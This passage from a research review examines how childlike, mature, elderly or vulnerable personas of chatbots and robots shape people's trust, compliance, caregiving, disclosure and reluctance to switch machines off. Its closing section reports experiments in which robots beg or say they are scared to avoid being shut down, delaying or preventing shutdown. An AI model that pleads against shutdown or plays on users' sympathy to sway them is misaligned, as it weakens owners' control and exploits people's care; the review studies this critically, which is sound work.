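Psychologists have two theories of how expectations affect judgement. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so a flattering description should improve their opinion of the agent. According to contrast theory, they judge the agent by the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a flattering description can lower their opinion of it. The competence results fit contrast theory, while the warmth results gave some support to assimilation theory.

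People who had read no description of the agent rated it about as competent as a recent graduate. It therefore did far better than people would expect of a toddler and slightly worse than they would expect of a trained professional.

This mechanism depends on good performance. An agent that booked the wrong flight would confirm the toddler description rather than exceed it, and Khadpe and colleagues leave failed tasks and less capable agents to future research. The experiments also predate chatbots built on large language models. Participants in 2020 probably expected a clumsy bot and got a fluent one. People who now use capable chatbots every day may not believe that a chatbot is like a toddler, which would weaken the effect. But they also start with higher expectations, so a modest description could lower them further. The 2020 results don't show which of these two differences matters more.

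The experiments also did not measure deference or trust. Participants chose a holiday from a list of options and never had to decide whether to accept advice they doubted. One of the two questions about cooperation asked how likely they were to help the AI, which is closer to protectiveness than to deference. The toddler result is good evidence that people were pleased with the service, but it doesn't show that they would follow a toddler persona's advice over their own judgment.

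### Younger and older advisers

Health advice is a better test of deference because the user has something to lose. *Anthropomorphic Interfaces on Automation Trust, Dependence, and Performance* (Pak, 2015) reprints a 2014 experiment by Pak, McLaughlin and Bass in which 60 students and 47 older adults (mean age 73) imagined they had just learned they had diabetes. They read 24 short scenarios in which a phone app gave advice beside a picture of a young or old, male or female health-care provider. The screen also stated how often the app had been right in the past (45, 70 or 95 per cent of the time). Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

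The paper reports that participants trusted older agents more than younger ones, but the overall difference was tiny. The claim rests on a coefficient of 0.38 points, which applies only to female agents with the 45 per cent record because the statistical model lets the effect of age vary with gender and track record. Adding up the published coefficients for all twelve combinations gives average trust scores of about 4.78 for older agents and 4.73 for younger ones. The same calculation reproduces the experiment's overall average of 4.75, which supports this reading. Improving the app's record from 45 to 95 per cent raised trust by about 1.6 points.

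Students trusted the older agents more when the app had the 45 per cent record, although this effect explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The agent's age made no reliable difference to students when the app had a better record, or to older participants whatever the record.

*User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants*, a Clemson University thesis (Watkins, 2021), found a very different result for voices. Sixty-one younger and 51 older adults asked a simulated smart speaker questions about diabetes and heard the answers in four computer-generated voices. They rated their trust in the younger voices at 71 out of 100 and in the older voices at 58. The partial eta squared was 0.35, well above the 0.14 threshold for a large effect.

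However, the voices differed in more than age. They spoke different sentences, and the software slowed the older voices to about 50 or 60 per cent of normal speed while leaving the younger ones near normal. When participants explained their ratings, 42 of the 112 mentioned how confident the voice sounded. Someone who talks at half speed can easily sound unsure, so the thesis may have measured distrust of slow speech.

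Goodman, in *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, a North Carolina State dissertation, kept the voices more alike. The older and younger versions came from the same stock recording, but the older one was 15 per cent slower, 12 per cent lower in pitch and somewhat rougher. Seventy-seven people aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over heard the voices recommend urgent care, an appointment or self-care for a set of symptoms. Average trust in the four voices ranged only from 3.18 to 3.29 out of 5, and the choice of voice explained about 2 per cent of the variation. The younger male voice was trusted most and the older female voice second most, so neither age had a consistent advantage.

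The gap may have shrunk because speed no longer gave the younger voices an advantage, or because the voices seemed closer in age. On average, listeners estimated the two male voices' ages at 34 and 43, and the two female voices' at 32 and 39.

Participants' comments help explain why an older voice does not automatically earn trust. Eight people described the older male voice as knowledgeable or something similar, and nobody described the younger female voice that way. But nine people found the older male voice unfriendly. Older voices may well sound "wiser", as the Centre for Ageing Better's review reports, but the same listener may also find them cold, which can offset any gain in trust.

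Listeners tended to trust a voice more when they felt similar to it. This perceived similarity explained between 13 and 21 per cent of the variation in trust, depending on the voice, whereas an actual match in gender and broad age group did not predict trust. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people may decide that a voice resembles them after they come to trust it.

### Voice age and shopping

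Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, studied persuasion instead of trust. The 335 participants each heard one type of voice read six reviews of household products and said how likely they were to buy each product. They then rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

The effect of age depended on gender. Participants found the middle-aged female voice less persuasive than both the middle-aged male voice (by 0.67 points, or 0.4 standard deviations) and the younger female voice (by 0.63 points, or 0.38 standard deviations). Both differences are small. Some participants praised the middle-aged male voices for sounding confident and experienced, and some found the younger female voices soothing.

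Age and gender had no significant direct effect on purchase decisions. The researchers found only an indirect link, through how persuasive participants found the voice. But participants rated persuasiveness after saying what they would buy, so some may have called a voice convincing because they had already decided to follow its review. Participants also spent no money. Tone had more influence than age, with positive and neutral voices clearly more persuasive than sad or frustrated ones.

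The four experiments compared quite different ages:

| Study | Younger persona | Older persona | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pak | Picture of a young health-care provider | Picture of an older one | Almost none overall |
| Watkins | Voices that listeners put at about 17 to 26 | Voices that listeners put at about 46 to 57 | Younger voices trusted more, by 13 points out of 100 |
| Goodman | Voices that listeners put at 32 and 34 | Voices that listeners put at 39 and 43 | Small and inconsistent |
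| Pias and colleagues | Voices meant to sound 20 to 30 | Voices meant to sound 40 to 50 | Reversed with the voice's gender |

### Missing ages

Hardly any of this evidence concerns old age. The "older" voices in the two theses sounded middle-aged. Pias and colleagues made voices meant to sound 60 to 70, but dropped them because listeners in pilot tests had trouble telling how old they were. Goodman's voices had the same problem, even though the adjustments copied real changes in ageing speech. A company that wants an elderly voice may have to exaggerate the signs of age, which may produce the slow, hesitant delivery that probably made listeners trust the older voices less in Watkins's thesis.

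The results for older-looking machines conflict. Watkins describes a 2020 experiment by Pak and colleagues in which people watched videos of a robot working with a person. They trusted a young-looking robot more when it succeeded at a mental task, but trusted an older-looking robot less for the same success. This fits the stereotype of old people as warm but not very capable, whereas the similar results for older and younger faces in the diabetes app do not.

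The agents' occupation may explain the difference. Pak's team notes that people tend to picture a doctor as an older man, and knowing someone's job can soften stereotypes about their age. An old face on a medical app suggests long experience as well as possible decline. If so, an elderly persona would do better as a doctor or gardening adviser than as technical support, although none of these experiments compared occupations.

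These experiments also didn't test childlike advisers. The young health-care providers were adults, and the youngest persona was the male voice in Watkins's thesis that students took for a 17-year-old. The results can help a designer choose between a voice that sounds 30 and one that sounds 45, but they are almost no help in designing a chatbot that seems to be six.

### Status, size and fear

Adults are usually taller than children and have more authority, so a childlike robot differs from a mature one in size and status as well as age. Researchers have varied these features separately.

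*A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Saunderson and Nejat (2021) presented a robot as either an authority figure or a peer. People were more willing to follow the peer's requests, which is evidence against the idea that a robot gains compliance by acting like someone in charge. But a peer isn't a child, so the result does not show that lowering a persona's status further would increase compliance further.

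Faber and colleagues tested height with a robot that looked like a small service table on wheels. They added or removed a module to make it 132 or 95 centimetres tall, and kept everything else the same. A hidden operator drove the robot, which did not speak. Forty-four students did a short computer task in the laboratory and then heard that the experiment was over. While each student waited for course credit, the robot rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question survey. The students could refuse, or stop after any block of 25 questions.

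About as many students picked up the tablet from the short robot (17 of 22) as from the tall one (15 of 22), but those who met the short robot answered more questions. With human requesters, by contrast, people tend to comply more with someone tall. The students' compliance was real, because they gave up their own time when they thought nobody was testing them.

The experiment is limited evidence about childlike personas. A service table does not look like a child, so height was probably not an age cue. The students were sitting in armchairs, and the tall robot may have stood above their eye level. People in an earlier study disliked this in a robot they were talking to, and other research found that people feel safer with shorter robots. The students may have stayed longer with the short robot because it was less imposing rather than because they felt protective towards it.

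The type of request probably also matters. Filling in a survey is a favour, and the babyface research gives some reason to expect people to do more favours for someone who seems weak. Rae and colleagues (2013) found that operators of telepresence robots, which carry a remote person's voice and image, had less authority when the robot was shorter than the person they were talking to. People may therefore be more willing to do a favour for a small machine but less likely to be persuaded by it, although no single experiment here tested both.

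A robot's display of fear can also increase compliance. According to Faber and colleagues, Moshkina (2012) found that people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it showed nervousness and fear. Fear is a vulnerability cue, but in an emergency it also implies that the danger is real. Participants may have taken the warning seriously without wanting to protect the robot. The result can't be applied to a chatbot that says it is afraid of being alone, because that fear doesn't signal a danger to users.

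### Children and a talking doll

The participants so far were adults. Children might defer to a childlike machine because it seems like a friend, or ignore it because it seems younger than they are. In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested 40 children aged 4 to 10 with My Friend Cayla, a commercial talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. The researchers secretly controlled its speech.

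The children first watched five short videos and judged whether the action in each was "OK" or "not OK". Two of the actions were moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, and three broke minor social rules, such as taking out a toy during snack time. Twelve children then played tic-tac-toe with the doll and 14 with an adult. These children answered again after hearing their partner call every action "OK". Another 14 answered twice with no partner.

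Compared with the children who had no partner, those with the adult conformed significantly more often on the social rules, and those with the doll conformed more often on the moral questions. The doll result was surprising because children usually hold more firmly to moral judgements. With only 12 children in the doll group and several comparisons, it could easily be due to chance. Williams and colleagues also suggest that some children were experimenting to see how the doll would react.

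In the next test, a researcher gave the child a box with a surprise inside, asked the child not to look, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to open it, starting with hints and ending with an instruction. Eight of the 31 children opened the box early, six of them in the adult's group. On average, children with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds, while those with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds, about as long as children on their own.

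Several children corrected the doll. One called it "very naughty" and moved the box out of its reach. Williams and colleagues suggest that these children saw the doll as a younger peer who still had to learn the rules. If so, a childlike persona would lose influence over children who are older than it appears to be, and might make them feel responsible for its behaviour.

The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it had no adult-looking doll. The adult differed from the doll in being human as well as in apparent age, and had deliberately been silly and lost games to win the children over. Williams and colleagues expect a machine that looks or sounds like an adult to have more influence, but they did not test one.

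Across the group, the children's ratings of the doll's intelligence and truthfulness were unrelated to how often they changed their answers. One boy never gave in to the doll and often scolded it, yet afterwards said that it always told the truth. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the adult experiments, most of which relied on ratings.

### Forgiveness for mistakes

Khadpe and colleagues interpret their results as showing, roughly, that users will forgive a cute assistant for errors that would annoy them in a serious one. They write that people are less forgiving when they expect competence. But their agents made few real mistakes. The agents sometimes lacked information, and the conversations otherwise went well.

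The only direct question about errors came in the experiment where participants read a description of the agent instead of using it. The researchers averaged people's willingness to tolerate errors with their willingness to cooperate. On this measure, the professional scored 3.40 out of 5 and the toddler 1.65. People evidently do not expect to be patient with a toddler-like assistant, even if they become patient after it has served them well.

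The two experiments on diabetes advice contradict each other on how a poor track record affects trust in a young female persona. When the app had been right only 45 per cent of the time, participants trusted Pak's young female agent less than the young male one. In Watkins's thesis, the young female voice was trusted most at the same 45 per cent accuracy, scoring 65 out of 100 against 45 to 55 for the other three voices. Watkins had predicted the opposite, based on Pak's result. In both experiments the poor record was only a number on the screen and the advice itself was always correct, so participants were discounting a warning rather than forgiving an actual mistake.

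Pak's team describes an experiment by Parasuraman and Miller (2004) in which people diagnosed faults in aircraft engines with the help of an automated adviser. They trusted a polite adviser that was right 60 per cent of the time as much as a rude one that was right 80 per cent of the time, and performed equally well with both. The experiment tested politeness rather than cuteness, but it shows that a pleasant manner can hide a substantial difference in accuracy.

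Research on babyfaced executives suggests that people lose such tolerance when they see strong contrary evidence, unless they are distracted. By analogy, users might forgive a cute assistant for playing the wrong song but blame it as much as any other assistant for giving the wrong medication dose. Distracted users might forgive both errors, and forgiving a wrong dose would be dangerous.

### Whether maturity earns deference

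The best support for the claim that mature personas gain deference and childlike ones lose it comes from people's willingness to try a system. People would much rather try a "trained professional" than a "toddler", and they can't follow advice from a system they never use. Maturity also affects how people describe an adviser, as shown by the comments describing male voices as knowledgeable and experienced.

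The advantage of seeming older is hard to find once people have something else to judge by. A stated track record affected trust far more than an older face did, and in Watkins's thesis the younger voices did much better than the older ones. The benefit also seems to depend on gender. In the shopping experiment, a middle-aged voice sounded persuasive if it was male but not if it was female, so the apparent benefit of maturity may partly come from sounding like a man with a low voice.

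The results for one form of deference, doing favours, do not fit the claim at all. Students did more unpaid work for the short robot than for the tall one, and participants complied more with the peer robot than with the authority robot. Neither the short robot nor the peer robot was childlike, but these results make it risky to assume that a persona without authority has no influence.

The doll experiment comes closest to directly testing the other half of the claim, and its results were mixed. Children resisted the doll when it urged them to break a rule an adult had just given them, but some went along with what it said about whether hitting or teasing was acceptable, so parents can't safely assume that a toddler-like toy has no influence.

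A better experiment would give one chatbot a childlike, a mature and an elderly persona, keep its words the same and measure how far people move towards its advice. Suppose a user guesses that a repair will cost £400, the chatbot estimates £600 and the user settles on £500. The user has moved half of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. If the chatbot were wrong half of the time, the weights would also show whether a persona makes people better at using advice, which would raise the weight of good advice only, or more obedient, which would raise the weight of both good and bad advice. Ending each session with a request for a small favour would show whether the persona whose advice people follow most is also the one they are most willing to help.

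## Experiments on caregiving, helping and disclosure

People may hold a machine, comfort it or tell it a secret even if they ignore its advice. Most experiments on these reactions varied what a robot said or did rather than how old it seemed, so they are better evidence about vulnerability cues than about age cues.

### Baby-like robots in dementia care

Some care homes give people with dementia a doll to look after, which is called doll therapy. Holding and soothing the doll gives them something to do and talk about. Engineers in Japan have built robots for the same use. One of these, HIRO, is the size of a baby and plays recordings of a real infant's voice. It has an abstract body and no facial features because its designers expect people to imagine the rest from a few basic cues.

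*Baby schema in human-robot physical interaction* (Feng, Yamato and colleagues, 2025) studied how a robot's likeness to a baby influences the care people give it. The researchers had in mind understaffed nursing homes, where dementia leaves residents lonely, anxious and reluctant to talk. They reportedly counted caregiving acts while participants handled five faceless plush robots, which differed in baby likeness and voice, for one minute each. More baby-like robots reportedly received more care, but the gains shrank as the robots became more realistic.

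If that pattern is right, the findings from ratings of infant and robot pictures extend to actual behaviour. It would also support a neglected part of Lorenz's idea, because the effect of a robot without a face can't come from large eyes or a small chin, and would have to come from the body, the voice or both. Shrinking gains from added realism would help care homes, since a simple robot is presumably cheaper than a lifelike one and less likely to convince a confused resident that it is a real baby.

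One minute of handling the robot can't show whether a resident will still pick it up after a month or talk more to staff because of it. It also doesn't measure deference, because people can rock a robot without trusting anything it tells them.

### Robots that children teach

In a 2012 study, Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe took what they called a care-receiving robot into an English school for Japanese children aged 3 to 6 and had the children teach it. They reported that the children looked after the robot and learned new English verbs by teaching them to it.

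When a robot gets a word wrong, a child has a reason to practice the word by repeating it and showing what it means. Williams and colleagues also saw children correct the talking doll that urged them to open a forbidden box. The doll's low standing seemed to reduce its influence, but low standing is useful in a classroom because the child has to take charge.

The robot may not have to seem young for this to work. The child may be responding to its mistakes, which a tall robot with an adult voice could also make. Comparing a childlike robot pupil with a mature-looking one that made the same mistakes would show whether apparent youth adds anything.

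Chandra, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Can a Child Feel Responsible for Another*, tested a robot as a supervisor. Forty children aged 6 to 8 worked in pairs, with one child teaching the other to write letters and words on a tablet while either an adult or a robot supervised. The child acting as teacher felt more responsible when the supervisor was a robot. The experiment doesn't replicate Tanaka and Matsuzoe's work, because the pupil was another child, but it suggests that robots may also help children learn by leaving them more room to take responsibility than an adult would.

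### Robots that admit weakness

A robot can seem vulnerable through its words alone, so vulnerability is easier to isolate than age. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues placed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in 51 groups of three people. Each group played 30 rounds of a game in which each of the four players had to build a railway route on a tablet. If one player failed, the whole group failed the round. The researchers rigged the game so that everyone, including the robot, failed twice.

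In some groups the robot made a vulnerable comment after each round, such as an apology for its mistake and a reminder that "robots make mistakes too". In others it made a factual comment of about the same length, such as how many rounds the group had completed. In the remaining groups it said nothing between rounds. People talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game in groups with the vulnerable robot, compared with 124 seconds with the factual robot and 120 with the silent one.

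Most of that extra talk was between the humans. Going by the published totals, the vulnerable robot's comments roughly doubled the conversation, but people directed a similar share of their speech to the robot in both conditions, about 12 per cent to the vulnerable one and 11 per cent to the factual one. In comments after the game, people in the vulnerable robot's groups were more likely to describe their group as positive and fun, but no more likely to describe it as supportive.

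The experiment defined "vulnerable" comments broadly. They included jokes, which the researchers counted because a joke can fall flat, and personal stories, one of them a boast about the robot's undefeated soccer team. When 210 online judges compared pairs of comments, they picked the intended one as more vulnerable by nearly three to one. But a robot that jokes and chats about soccer also seems more informal than one that recites percentages, and informality alone could get people talking. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a robot's manner affects a group, but weaker evidence that admitting weakness causes the effect. Its main results do not concern trust in the robot or a wish to protect it.

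*Tell Me More* (Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues, 2016) seated 61 students aged 14 to 18, each alone, with a robot tutor. The robot was a box with a small screen for a face, and students built an electronic circuit on top of it for about 14 minutes. A hidden operator triggered its recorded lines. The vulnerable version said things like "Every time I run a new program I get a bit stressed", while the other version said that each new program changed what it could do. Half of the students in each group met a robot that also moved its arms and changed its colour and expression. All versions asked the same five personal questions, including whether the student ever worried about not doing well.

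Students gave the vulnerable robot higher scores for trust (6.1 against 5.4 out of 7) and companionship (5.5 against 4.9). The researchers first measured trust with ten questions in three groups and found no significant effect. They then kept one question from each group because students had given nearly top marks on the others. One of the three remaining questions asked whether the robot had "a warm and caring attitude", and the companionship scale asked whether it was warm and kind. The researchers' conclusion that trust explains the rise in companionship may therefore partly reflect this overlap between the questions.

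The results for disclosure depend on how it was measured. Students who met the vulnerable robot did not rate themselves as more disclosing, but the two questions were about revealing things unintentionally or without control, not about how much they revealed. In the transcripts, 16 of the 31 students with the vulnerable robot made personal, emotional statements, compared with 9 of the 30 with the other version. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is suggestive at most.

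The transcripts also show that students reacted differently to the robot's disclosures. When the robot said it was lonely and had few friends, one student replied that they didn't have many friends either, while others gave curt answers. Martelaro and colleagues suspect that the curt students found the disclosures unbelievable, or too intimate from a machine they had just met. Average scores could hide this difference, and a companion that says it is lonely might appeal to some users and put others off.

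Tsumura and Yamada (2024), in *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position*, showed 564 adults in Japan a silent video of a robotic learning assistant introducing itself in text. The text covered one of six topics, such as the robot's hobbies, its appearance or the pressures of its work. The topic changed how much empathy people felt for the robot but not how much they trusted it, which suggests that protectiveness can change while deference stays the same. Every version disclosed something, so the experiment compared kinds of disclosure and didn't test the effect of disclosure against none.

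### Hurting and sparing robots

Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, asked people to shake a robot that sometimes didn't respond and sometimes made pitiful sounds or showed other signs people associate with pain. According to the university, participants were less willing to shake the robot again after it had seemed to suffer. In another of her experiments, people chose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that most had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once the robot cried.

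These participants seem to have given up a few minutes of interest to protect the robot. They may instead have wanted to avoid the unpleasant sound of crying. Testing a robot that made an equally unpleasant buzz when shaken would help to rule that out.

People may protect a robot without becoming convinced that it feels. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that people credited a robot with more capacity for pain when someone harmed it than when nobody did. They found no evidence that the robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions changed this effect. The title of *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* suggests that helping may work in a similar way. If so, the usual account that people see a mind and then decide to care is incomplete. A product that keeps asking users to look after it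 might lead them to see it as something that needs care.

Sari Nijssen, also of Radboud, and colleagues asked how far such concern would go when human lives were at stake. According to LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), participants read hypothetical dilemmas in which they could save a group of injured people by sacrificing one individual, who was either a human, a humanlike robot or a plainly mechanical robot. Some participants first read a story that presented the robot as compassionate, or as having perceptions, experiences and thoughts. The more human the robot seemed, the less willing people were to sacrifice it, and many of those who had read about its feelings said they would let the injured people die to spare it.

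A second study separated feelings from agency. According to The NESS (2019), a science blog, crediting the robot with feelings had a larger effect than crediting it with agency. That fits Gray and colleagues' prediction that people most want to spare characters high in experience. The blog's hypothetical example of a cute robot with cartoonish sad eyes gaining the same protection goes further than the experiment, because participants had read that the robot had feelings, which is a much more explicit claim than large eyes make.

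Participants give up nothing by saving a robot in a hypothetical dilemma, and those who have just read about its feelings may guess that the feelings are supposed to matter. Their answers are therefore poor predictors of what people would do in a real emergency, but better evidence of which descriptions make a robot seem to deserve protection.

Appearance may matter less than behaviour, at least to children. In Nijssen's doctoral research, the number of stickers children shared with a robot depended on how humanlike its behaviour was, regardless of how it looked. Innovation Origins also reports that adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but that the same appearance caused distrust when their own lives needed saving. Looking human thus increased protectiveness and reduced deference. The theories predict this pattern for childlike personas, but these robots differed in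 human likeness, not age.

Concern for robots is also easy to override. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, a paper on switching robots off, describes how Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot. In the original, participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and an experimenter urged them on if they hesitated. When the victim was a robot, every participant went to the maximum of 450 volts. Bartneck's participants would have had to defy the experimenter to spare the robot, whereas those in Wieringa's experiment could do so by putting up with some boredom.

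### What people tell childlike robots

Robots might be useful for interviewing children about bullying or abuse, because a child may fear an adult's reaction. In *Using Robots to Interview Children About Bullying*, Bethel, Henkel and colleagues (2016) gave 60 children aged 8 to 12 the same spoken questionnaire, with a robot interviewing half and a human interviewing the other half. Few of the answers differed significantly. Children were more likely to tell the robot that fellow students were teased about their looks, but with so many questions, one such difference could easily be due to chance.

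The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the most important question. Bethel and colleagues report that only 9 of the 60 children said they had themselves been bullied in the past month. If 15 per cent of children would tell a human and 30 per cent would tell a robot, researchers would need about 120 children with each interviewer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This study had 30. The result makes an enormous difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

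Children may say they can confide more in a robot than in a person, but experiments have found that they respond to both in much the same way. In another of Bethel's experiments, a two-foot-tall Nao that introduced itself as Will asked children about life at school. More than half of them said they could confide in the robot in a way they couldn't with a human, according to Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020). But when researchers gave children aged 4 to 6 a secret to keep, and an adult and a robot each tried to coax it out of them, the children were about as willing to tell one as the other. Children aged 7 to 9 also behaved much the same with an adult interviewer and with KASPAR, another humanoid robot.

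A University of Cambridge team used a Nao, a robot 60 centimetres tall with a child's voice, to ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their happy and sad memories of the past week. Some of the children told it about problems they had not shared with their parents. The study compared the robot with questionnaires that children and parents filled in, not with an adult asking the same questions, so it does not show that children open up more to a robot than to an adult, although Future Care Capital's *Children more likely to disclose mental health issues to a robot* (2022) presents it as evidence of this. Some children may simply have responded to having a patient listener for 45 minutes. The researchers conclude more modestly, as Collins reports for the university, that robots could help children share things they are not comfortable sharing at first.

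Adults may also confide more in a machine when honesty could have bad consequences for them. Mother Jones describes research in which American service members reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to an on-screen interviewer named Ellie than in their official post-deployment health survey. Ellie looks like a grown woman, so the effect doesn't depend on a childlike appearance. In three other experiments, where less was at stake, adults disclosed more overall to another person than to a humanoid robot or a voice assistant. How much people disclose to a machine, relative to the alternative, probably depends as much on the alternative as on the machine. They may tell a robot more than they would write on a form that goes on file, but less than they would tell a sympathetic person.

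None of this research both varied a machine's apparent age and measured what people told it. The interview studies compared small robots with human adults or with questionnaires, and Khadpe and colleagues described a chatbot as a toddler but did not measure disclosure. No published experiment, including from 2025 and 2026, seems to have measured how much adults reveal to the same chatbot when it has a childlike, mature or elderly persona. The closest designs vary something else, such as whether a robot talks to children like a person or like a machine, which changed how long the conversations lasted. *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) draws on 142 interviews about bullying with children aged 8 to 17, conducted by three different robots. Using several robots is a step towards learning which features matter, but the study did not include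 an adult-looking robot matched to a childlike one.

### Youth, vulnerability or lack of threat

A child may tell a small robot about being bullied because the robot seems like another child, seems to have troubles of its own, or seems unable to scold or punish. Researchers often don't separate these explanations. Hatice Gunes, who leads the Cambridge laboratory, suggests that a child-sized robot is easier to relate to as a peer. Her colleague Nida Itrat Abbasi calls the same robot "child-sized, and completely non-threatening" in The Brighter Side of News' *Robots can assess children’s mental wellbeing, study finds*, and adds that children may feel they won't get into trouble for sharing secrets with it. Every child in the Cambridge study met the same robot, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

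| Experiment | What differed | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Baby likeness and voice | Seeming babyish, though babies also seem helpless |
| Traeger and colleagues | The robot's comments | Vulnerability, mixed with humour and informality |
| Martelaro and colleagues | The robot's statements and, separately, its expressiveness | Vulnerability, mixed with emotional language |
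| Wieringa's shaking experiments | Silence or signs of pain | Vulnerability, mixed with unpleasant noise |
| Bethel and colleagues | A robot or a human interviewer | None of the three, because the robot differs from an adult in all of them |

Vulnerability is the best-supported cause, because several experiments varied it while keeping the robot's body the same. When the robots apologised, worried or cried, people talked more, rated them as better companions or stopped hurting them, even though the robots' apparent age hadn't changed. A persona therefore doesn't need to seem childlike to draw care. It is less clear whether seeming childlike is enough without any sign of need, and we can't determine this from the baby-like robots.

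The most plausible explanation for disclosure is that people find the robot unthreatening, but the evidence is mainly what they said afterwards. Students in Martelaro's experiment repeatedly said they trusted the robot because it had no reason to judge them, gossip or pass on what they told it. One who had met the factual version was sure that it would not do anything "nefarious" with the information. In fact, a person in another room was operating the robot, and the researchers recorded and transcribed every session. A forensic interviewer also listened in while Will questioned the children. These studies were supervised, but they show that people judge how safe a listener is by the machine in front of them, even though they cannot tell from it who else can hear.

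An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by independently varying whether the robot has a child's or an adult's voice, whether it mentions worries of its own, and whether it says that a teacher will read the answers. If the robot's apparent youth drives disclosure, children should tell the childlike robot more even when they know a teacher will read their answers. If lack of threat drives it, children should disclose little to either voice after that warning, and should tell an adult-sounding robot that promises privacy, and keeps the promise, as much as they tell a childlike one.

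## Experiments on switching robots off

Reluctance to switch a robot off matters more than most other signs of protectiveness, because the off switch is the simplest control an owner has over a machine. People can rock a robot or tell it a secret and still switch it off. In several experiments, researchers let people get to know a robot and then told or invited them to switch it off. They varied the robot's manners, its pleas and how it moved as it lost power, but not its apparent age.

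### A robot that begged

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden combination of colours, with a robot called iCat. The robot was 38 centimetres tall and could move its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. It worked with the participant for eight minutes while an experimenter in another room secretly controlled it. Software made its suggestions either good or poor, and the robot either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

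Participants were told beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately began to beg. As participants turned a dial to switch it off, its speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

All of them switched it off, but some took much longer than others. The average times, in seconds, were:

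| | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 | 11.8 |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot as the one that was neither. The groups were very small, two with eight people each and two with 11. Given the published spread in times, the true average for the intelligent, agreeable robot could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 54 seconds.

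Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people saw the intelligent, agreeable robot as more alive. However, they used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, so hesitation isn't independent evidence that it seemed alive. Participants may have hesitated because they were sorry to erase a useful partner, or because they were letting a polite one finish speaking. Time spent listening to the robot's pleas counted as hesitation because timing began with the experimenter's order.

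The experiment suggests that people are slower to switch off a robot that seems both capable and agreeable. This is some evidence against the idea that people would hesitate longer over a childlike persona, because most babyface research predicts that such personas will seem less capable. The closest match to an agreeable but less capable persona was the agreeable robot that gave poor suggestions, and people switched it off about as quickly as the disagreeable robot that gave good ones. The robot begged in every version, so the experiment can't show whether begging made a difference.

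### A plea against silence

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao, the robot Traeger and Bethel also used. They planned a week of activities with it and then answered its questions about their preferences, such as pizza or pasta.

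With some participants, the robot was chatty and personal. It joked about eating a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday, with cake and "hopefully many, many presents". With others, it only acknowledged answers and gave instructions. The experimenter secretly chose its replies from a script.

At the end, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that the data needed saving and that participants could switch off the robot if they liked. The robot then said nothing in half of the sessions, and in the other half it cried out, asking them not to and adding, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

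Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object left it on (30.2 per cent), compared with one of the 42 who did not (2.4 per cent), a difference of about 28 percentage points. The standard error of each share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of people in the group. It is 7.0 points for the group that heard the objection and 2.4 points for the other group. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a standard error of 7.4 points for the difference. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or 14.5 points either way, so the interval runs from roughly 13 to 42 points.

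This formula can be misleading when a count is close to zero, as it is for the silent robot. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small counts, gives nearly the same range, from 13 to 43 percentage points. The plea therefore almost certainly kept some people from switching the robot off, but the experiment doesn't show whether it affected one person in eight or two in five. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 30 still switched the robot off.

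The researchers asked all 14 people who had left the robot on why they did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. One man wrote that "as a good human" you don't want to make anything experience fear. Six did not want to act against the robot's will. Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

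Of the two most common reasons, feeling sorry for a frightened robot is protectiveness, while respecting its stated wish is closer to compliance. An adult-sounding robot that showed no fear could in principle get the same result by asking firmly.

The chatty robot sounded rather like a child when it talked about its birthday and presents, but its manner made no reliable difference to whether people switched it off. The researchers designed this version to seem sociable, not young, and a sample of 85 could easily miss a modest effect. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that ten minutes of childlike talk discourages people from switching a robot off as much as a single sentence expressing fear does.

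### Reading hesitation

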